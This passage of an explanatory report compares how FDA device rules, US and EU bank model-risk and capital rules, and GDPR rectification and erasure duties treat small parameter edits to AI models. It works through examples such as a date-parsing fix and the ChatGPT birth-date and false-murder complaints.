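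According to the FDA's slides on the guidance, the impact assessment should cover each modification separately and all of them together. Manufacturers can get 510(k) clearance for a new device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, they have to compare the new one with the version before those changes. This prevents the kind of gradual drift that an operator could hide by measuring every edit from the latest checkpoint.

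### Banks in the United States

Banks use models to estimate losses, detect fraud and decide whom to lend to. For 15 years, the main US guidance on controlling the risks of these models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued in 2011. Under SR 11-7, banks were supposed to validate material changes to a model. They were also supposed to ensure that only approved people could change the model's computer code and that an auditor could trace every change.

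In April 2026, the agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Validation still means checking a model's design, comparing its outputs with real outcomes and monitoring it in use. The guidance sets no fixed trigger for repeating validation. The timing and nature of validation depend on factors including the "frequency and scope of model changes", the model's purpose and the limits of the data.

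"Scope" is the closest term in any of these regimes to the size of an edit, but the agencies don't define it or connect it to parameters. A bank could adopt a policy of shorter validation for edits to one output layer than for changes to the whole model, but it would have to justify that policy by the effect on its business. The agencies recommend stricter oversight for models that influence large portfolios or important decisions, and a one-parameter edit to such a model could matter more than completely replacing a minor model.

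The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of the law or to unsafe practices. Sullivan & Cromwell describe the new approach as more flexible than the old one, with a narrower definition of a model.

#### Generative models

The April guidance covers AI that produces scores or classifications. It does not cover generative AI, such as chatbots, or agents that carry out tasks, which the OCC called new and rapidly changing in *Model Risk Management* (2026), its bulletin announcing the guidance. The OCC also said that the agencies planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI.

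In November 2026, the OCC published a separate framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, following a recent executive order. The framework classifies risk by the consequences of a failure, the degree of human oversight and how much authority people have given the system, rather than by technical sophistication. In one example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

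According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may reassess each use and update its documentation after a material change. The documentation can cover what the system is for, which data it can access, what actions it can take and when a person has to step in. The framework creates no new requirements for banks, and banks largely decide for themselves which changes are material. Giving a chatbot permission to make refunds would probably be a material change, even if no parameters changed.

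### Banks in the EU

Some EU banks use internal models to calculate how much capital they need to cover losses. A lower estimate of risk lets a bank hold less capital, so banks have an incentive to change their models in ways that reduce the estimate. The EU's Delegated Regulation 529/2014 sorts model changes into categories, partly by how much they reduce risk-weighted assets, which are a bank's total loans and other exposures, adjusted for risk.

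For credit-risk models, the thresholds in the regulation are as follows.

| Effect of the change | What the bank has to do |
|---|---|
| Risk-weighted assets fall by at least 1.5% for the whole bank, or by at least 15% for the loans the model covers | Get the supervisor's approval first |
| They fall by at least 5% for the loans the model covers, but not enough to need approval | Notify the supervisor at least two months before |
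| Smaller falls, and rises | Notify the supervisor afterwards |

Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of €100 billion, of which €10 billion come from mortgages covered by one model. If an edit to the model cuts the mortgage figure by 7%, to €9.3 billion, the bank's total falls by 0.7% and the bank has to give two months' notice. If the edit cuts the mortgage figure by 16%, to €8.4 billion, the total falls by 1.6% and the bank needs approval.

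The regulation also lists changes that need approval or advance notice regardless of their effect on capital, such as certain changes to the definition of default. The EU revised its wider capital rules in 2024, so a bank has to check that these 2014 thresholds still apply to its model.

Changing one parameter can be enough to cross the highest threshold. Like the clinical classifier, many credit models calculate a probability from a weighted sum and a bias. If the bank lowers the bias by 1, a borrower's estimated probability of default falls from 1% to about 0.37%. Under the standard capital formula for mortgages, this roughly halves the risk-weighted assets for that loan. Retraining all the other parameters might hardly change the bank's total risk-weighted assets.

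A bank may not split one material change into several smaller ones to avoid approval. It must also document every change, recording the reason, the date, the loans affected, the effect on capital and the results of any independent validation. For models that need approval, the records must include the current and previous version numbers. A signed change log could supply the dates and version numbers, but the bank has to calculate the effect on capital by running the old and new versions on its loans.

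### One edit under every regime

Suppose a company finds that an eight-billion-parameter language model misreads dates written with the day first, taking 3 April for 4 March. The company corrects the error by training 80,000 of the weights, or 0.001% of the model, on ten million tokens of text. The company and its customers use the model in six ways.

| Use of the edited model | Is another review necessary? | Does the small number of changed weights help? |
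|---|---|---|
| The company, which didn't develop the original, releases the edited model in the EU | Probably not, because the edit used one 500,000th of the threshold compute | No, the amount of training text matters more |
| A lender uses it to score loan applicants in the EU, after the high-risk rules start to apply | Yes, if the change was unplanned and affects compliance | Only as supporting evidence |
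| A US device maker uses it to flag patients who are overdue for a scan | Not if the change is in an authorised plan and passes the tests | It makes the plan easier to write |
| A US bank uses it to score fraud risk | The bank decides, partly by the scope of the change | Possibly, if the bank's policy allows for it |
| A US bank uses it as a customer-service chatbot | The bank decides whether the change is material | Not in itself |
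| An EU bank uses it to estimate mortgage defaults for its capital calculation | Approval or advance notice if risk-weighted assets fall far enough | No |

The correction could have large effects in any of these uses. If one in ten medical records has day-first dates, the device may give different results for thousands of patients. Most of the new results should be better, but some patients who used to get a reminder will no longer get one. At the EU bank, reading payment dates correctly might show that fewer borrowers had paid late, which would lower the risk estimates and therefore the bank's capital requirement. The supervisor would then have to consider the change, even though it was tiny and correct.

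Because the edit is small, the company can give each customer a short, complete list of what changed. The bank can argue that its earlier review of the fraud model's design still holds, since the structure, inputs and purpose haven't changed. It could make the same argument even after retraining every weight on the same kind of data.

### Why a hospital or bank might still want small edits

Institutions that deploy models may prefer small edits in the hope of less retesting, reliable rollback, a base model that several users can share, and a clear record in case of a dispute.

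Little documentation shows hospitals or banks acting on these reasons. The Federal Reserve describes keeping an inventory of models as common industry practice among banks, and recommends that banks document, justify and evaluate any adjustments to a vendor's model. The OCC's framework covers recovery from failures. But neither document, nor the FDA's guidance, describes an institution that limits how many parameters an edit may change. The case for such limits comes mainly from research papers. Ait Hou and colleagues, for example, tested their clinical edit on collections of notes, not in a working hospital.

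#### Less retesting

An institution can safely skip a test when it can show that the edit doesn't affect the test's result. For instance, if an edit to the clinical classifier changes only the heart attack output, the earlier validation of the pneumonia predictions still holds.

An edit to the middle of a model gives no such assurance. The institution can still save work by running the old and new versions on past cases and reviewing only the answers that differ. If 120 out of 10,000 answers have changed, a doctor would review 120 cases. If none has changed, the institution can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 10,000 similar cases would change. The amount of work saved depends on how many answers change, regardless of how many weights were edited.

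For a sensitive use, even a rate of three changed answers in 10,000 may be too high. A hospital that processes a million notes a year could see up to 300 changed answers. Future cases may also differ from past ones, for example if the hospital opens a new department.

#### Exact rollback

Keeping edits small makes rollback easier only by saving storage, because a saved checkpoint can undo an edit of any size. An eight-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so keeping 50 old versions would take 800 gigabytes. If each version changed only 80,000 weights, storing the positions and old values of those weights for all 50 edits would take about 25 megabytes.

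The saving matters little for a single model, because 800 gigabytes fits on one ordinary disk. It matters more to a vendor with hundreds of customers, or to a hospital sending updates to many devices over slow connections. The operator also has to undo the edits in the right order, because if two edits changed the same weight, restoring the value from before the first would erase the second as well.

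#### One base model for several users

A vendor might serve 40 hospitals, each with its own corrections to the model. Forty complete copies would need 640 gigabytes of memory, while one shared copy with 40 small files of differences would need little more than 16, as long as the software can apply the right differences to each request. Software for low-rank adapters can do this, provided the vendor doesn't merge the adapters into the weights.

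Sharing also complicates the reviews. Each combination of base model and edit can behave differently, so the vendor has 40 versions to test. A fault in the shared model affects every hospital at once. When the vendor replaces the base model, it can't just add the old differences to the new weights, because a change that corrected an error in one model may do something else in another. The vendor then has to make and test each hospital's correction again.

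#### A record for disputes

A patient or loan applicant may challenge a decision years after a model made it. The institution then needs to know which version was in use and, ideally, to run it again. When edits are sparse, keeping every version takes little storage, since the institution can rebuild any of them from the base model and the log of changes. Providers of EU high-risk systems will have to keep technical documentation for ten years after release, which suggests how long such a record may be useful.

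To reproduce a decision, the institution needs the rebuilt weights, the original input, the instructions given to the model, the number format and the settings for any randomness. It also needs a record of which version handled the case. Without that record, a bank with a complete archive of its models could still be unable to show which one turned down a particular applicant.

Even a complete record doesn't show that the decision was right. Suppose an applicant complains that a bank's model rejected her because it misread a payment date. If the bank can rerun the old and corrected versions on her application, it can find out whether the error changed the result. It couldn't learn this from a list of the 80,000 weights that differ between the two versions.

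## Would a small edit satisfy a legal duty to erase or correct data?

A person who finds false or private information about herself in a chatbot's answers may have a legal right to have it corrected or erased. In the EU, this right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which doesn't specify how many parameters an operator must change. A small edit satisfies the law only if the operator can show that the edit achieved the required correction or erasure.

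### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR places its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For a chatbot, this is usually the company that runs it. Four duties matter most here.

- Accuracy, under Article 5(1)(d), means keeping personal data correct and taking every reasonable step to fix or erase errors without delay. The controller has to show what it did and why doing more would have been unreasonable.
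- Rectification, under Article 16, means correcting inaccurate data when the person concerned asks. The controller has to show that the right information has replaced the wrong information.
- Erasure, under Article 17, applies in listed cases, for example when the controller used the data unlawfully. The controller has to show that it no longer holds the data or that an exception applies.
- Accountability, under Article 5(2), means being able to demonstrate compliance with the other duties. An authority can therefore find a breach because the controller's evidence is too weak.

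Legal duties to erase or correct personal data always apply to such data in a training set, where deleting a record is much like deleting one from any other large database. They apply to the model only if it also holds personal data.

### When does a model hold personal data?

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, gave its answer in December 2024. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even though the model contains no separate record of anyone. The EDPB considers a model anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

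- that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model
- that someone could obtain the data by asking the model questions, whether or not they meant to.

An authority must consider every method that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model that anyone can download may therefore need tougher tests than one that only a company's employees can access.

The EDPB notes that some measures make personal data less likely to appear in answers without making it harder to extract from the model. An output filter does this, and an edit can too. For example, lowering one bias term in the clinical classifier would stop it from predicting a disease but leave the encoder unchanged.

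Passing a test is evidence only that a model resists the attacks in that test. If an operator asks an edited model a few direct questions, the answers don't show whether quantisation or further training would bring the data back.

The EDPB also lists documents that an authority should ideally look for, including those that record who tested the model and how, the measures taken throughout its life, and the ratio of training data to parameters. The list does not include the size of an edit, but a log of edits could serve as a record of those measures.

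#### The opposite view from Hamburg

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) concluded in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that large language models store no personal data. In its example, a model splits the invented name Mia Müller into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which identifies anybody. The model's parameters record how often such fragments occur together, which the authority regards as a pattern in the language, not information about a person.

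Researchers have extracted training data from language models, but Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) doubts that this changes the legal position. It argues that extraction may not count as a method people are reasonably likely to use, because an attacker needs expertise, time and usually the original training data to confirm that an answer was memorized, and the attack may be illegal.

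On this view, a person can demand correction or erasure of a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not of anything in the model. The operator could then comply by using a reliable filter, without editing any parameters.

The argument about tokens is weak, because a text file also stores a name as letters that mean nothing separately, yet the file contains the name. The EDPB holds that encoded information can still relate to a person if software can recover it. The argument about effort is stronger, but its strength depends on the model and on how easy extraction becomes.

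The HmbBfDI also maintains that adjusting particular parameters always puts the whole model at risk. It cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic made a chatbot talk constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge. But Anthropic did this deliberately, by amplifying one internal feature to a very high level. Long sequences of edits can ruin a model, but in 2022, well before the Hamburg paper, the editing method MEMIT changed thousands of answers in one batch with little effect on unrelated facts.

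#### Guidance since the opinion

The French authority, CNIL, follows the EDPB. Its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) applies people's rights to training data and to any model that isn't anonymous. CNIL considers that language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, especially about public figures. Germany's federal authority, BfDI, started from the EDPB's opinion in its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025).

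The law may change. *AI: EU Member States plan “digital expropriation” of Europeans* (noyb, 2026) describes a leaked proposal from the Irish presidency of the EU Council. The campaign group noyb opposes the proposal and says it would put the interests of AI companies above people's data rights.

### What authorities accept

CNIL regards retraining as the most effective remedy because it removes or corrects the data in the model itself. A controller can collect requests and retrain periodically. It normally has one month to respond to each request, or three if the case is complex. If the next retraining falls after that deadline, the controller can use a filter in the meantime.

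A filter can also be a long-term remedy if retraining would be disproportionate, provided the controller shows that the filter works well and that users can't get around it. CNIL prefers general rules that detect personal data in answers over a blacklist of people who have complained. The blacklist itself needs protection, and the gaps it leaves in a model's answers can reveal who is on it. Some unlearning methods also reveal whose data the operator deleted, because the model refuses to answer questions about those people.

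Whether a remedy is proportionate depends on the harm to the person and the cost to the controller. CNIL gives two examples:

- A public figure asks the developer of a large language model to erase him completely. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer can in principle refuse.
- A man discovers that an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of his claim. The developer must in principle offer a way to erase the data from the model.

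CNIL identifies two main techniques, neither of which is editing, but it allows for other effective methods. It says that research on unlearning often produces promising advances, and warns that controllers may later have to grant requests they can refuse now. A cheap edit that reliably removed one person's data would therefore make it harder for operators to refuse on grounds of cost.

The EDPB also mentions unlearning, but only as a possible safeguard. A company that relies on its "legitimate interests" to train on personal data has to weigh them against the interests of the people concerned. It can strengthen its case by letting people report memorised data and then trying to remove that data with suitable unlearning techniques. The EDPB doesn't state that using these techniques fulfils the duty to erase.

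Operators can't rely on technical difficulty alone to justify non-compliance. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* quotes a 2024 paper from the EDPB's task force on ChatGPT, which rejected "technical impossibility" as a justification. CNIL is more lenient and lets a controller reject some requests because of their cost.

### Orders to delete a whole model

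If a company trained a model on unlawfully obtained data, an EU authority can order it to erase part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, the authority can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the order must be proportionate, and the authority may consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used consumer protection law to order companies to delete models. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the remedy to a 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data illegally. The FTC ordered the company to delete any algorithms or equations that came wholly or partly from that data.

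The second case involved Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* reports that the settlement covered models the company had developed using photos and videos its users uploaded. The settlement, reached in January 2021, gave Everalbum 90 days to delete them. Later orders covered algorithms that Amazon's camera company Ring had derived from customers' videos, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and models that an education company had built from pupils' data, according to CyberScoop.

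A small edit would not satisfy an order like the one against Everalbum. The order covered every model developed "in whole or in part" with the data, and editing a model doesn't change how the company developed it. The company could train a new model on lawful data, but it couldn't keep the old one by showing that the data had affected only a few weights.

The FTC may now be less willing to use this remedy. On 30 March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador placed deleting data and algorithms among "the more extreme measures", as Hughes and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*. According to Law360, he added that all options remained available but that a remedy had to solve the problem. The same day, the FTC announced a settlement in which the dating companies OkCupid and Match agreed to stop allegedly deceptive uses of data.

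The FTC still orders companies to delete data. Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026) describes a June order to delete unnecessary data after a breach that affected more than 10.1 million people.

### One wrong birth date, three remedies

In April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong date of birth for a public figure. Max Schrems, the privacy campaigner who founded noyb, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure.

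According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because it had no way to do so. It could filter answers to prompts that contained his name, but only by blocking all information about him. OpenAI also didn't tell him what data it held about him or where the data came from.

#### A filter

A filter leaves every parameter unchanged (δ = 0). OpenAI could show Schrems tests in which the wrong date no longer appeared, but the model would still produce it behind the filter. Anyone who obtained the weights could run the model without the filter. A filter that blocks everything about him would also hide accurate information and would not supply the correct date that rectification requires.

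#### A factual edit

A method such as ROME could replace the date by making a rank-1 change to one weight matrix. In a model with eight billion parameters, editing a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix would change at most about 0.2% of the parameters. OpenAI could show Schrems how the model answered many wordings of the question before and after the edit. An auditor with both checkpoints could confirm that nothing outside that matrix had changed.

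This would be good evidence of rectification but poor evidence of erasure, because Holmov and colleagues could usually restore a model's preference for the old answer after such an edit. The edit would also put Schrems' real date of birth into the model. If he wanted the model to hold no date, the edit would have to make it answer "I don't know".

#### Retraining

Retraining would change almost every parameter. OpenAI could show Schrems that it had removed or corrected his records in the training data, and give an auditor the log of the new training run. Together, these would be the best evidence of erasure, as long as no other copy of the records remained in the data.

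But retraining might not correct the answer. ChatGPT may have generated the wrong date without learning it from any record, and a new model could generate another. Adding the right date to the training data would make a correct answer more likely but wouldn't guarantee one.

| Remedy | Parameters changed | Evidence for Schrems | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | None | The wrong date no longer appears in tests | The model can still produce it |
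| Factual edit | Up to 0.2% in this example | Correct answers to many versions of the question | Someone may be able to recover the old date |
| Retraining | Almost all | Corrected training data and a training log | The new model may invent another date |

An edit is the best remedy if he uses his right to have the date corrected, but retraining is better if he wants his data removed. Under Hamburg's approach, OpenAI would only have to deal with the false output, whatever the parameters contain.

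#### A complaint that asks for an edit

A more serious case may show whether an authority will accept an edit. ChatGPT told a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false but included his real home town and the correct number of sons. In a complaint to the Norwegian authority, noyb (2025) asked for an order requiring OpenAI to delete the output and "fine-tune" the model so that it gives accurate results about him.

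The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that OpenAI said the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models. ChatGPT now searches the web when someone asks about a person, and has stopped repeating the murder story. But noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) warns that the false information may still be in the model, and that Holmen can't be certain it is gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model. So the fine-tuning noyb requested might not give him the certainty he wants.

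Meyerdierks and Jansen (2026) report in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that Ireland's Data Protection Commission had taken over the case by October 2026. They also ask whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data in the first place, and answer that it depends on whether the statement appears to be fact or fiction. The story about Holmen read like a factual report.

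### Does it help that an edit is small?

The best legal argument for small edits is that they make it practical to act on individual requests. CNIL would accept the cost of retraining a large model as a reason to refuse some requests, but an operator could make and test a small edit within the one-month deadline. A signed log entry with the test results would help the operator meet its duty of accountability.

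Side effects also matter legally. If correcting one person's birth date changed the dates the model gives for other people, the operator would have created new inaccuracies. The operator would need to test answers about similar people, because a limit on the number of changed weights doesn't prevent this.

Small edits are also easier to distribute. Under Article 19, a controller that corrects or erases data generally has to tell everyone to whom it disclosed that data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. CNIL expects developers who retrain a model to give users the updated version. A short file of changed weights would make such updates quick, though the developer couldn't force people who had downloaded the old model to install it.

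The EDPB's test depends on whether someone can obtain the data, so an authority concerned with extraction has no reason to give an operator credit for changing only 0.001% of the weights. A very small edit may even call for closer examination, because methods that keep changes small have often left the targeted text recoverable.

Erasure also conflicts with keeping the means to undo an edit. An operator that deletes the old checkpoint but keeps a rollback file with the old values of the changed weights can still rebuild the model that held the person's data. To complete the erasure, the operator would have to destroy that file too.
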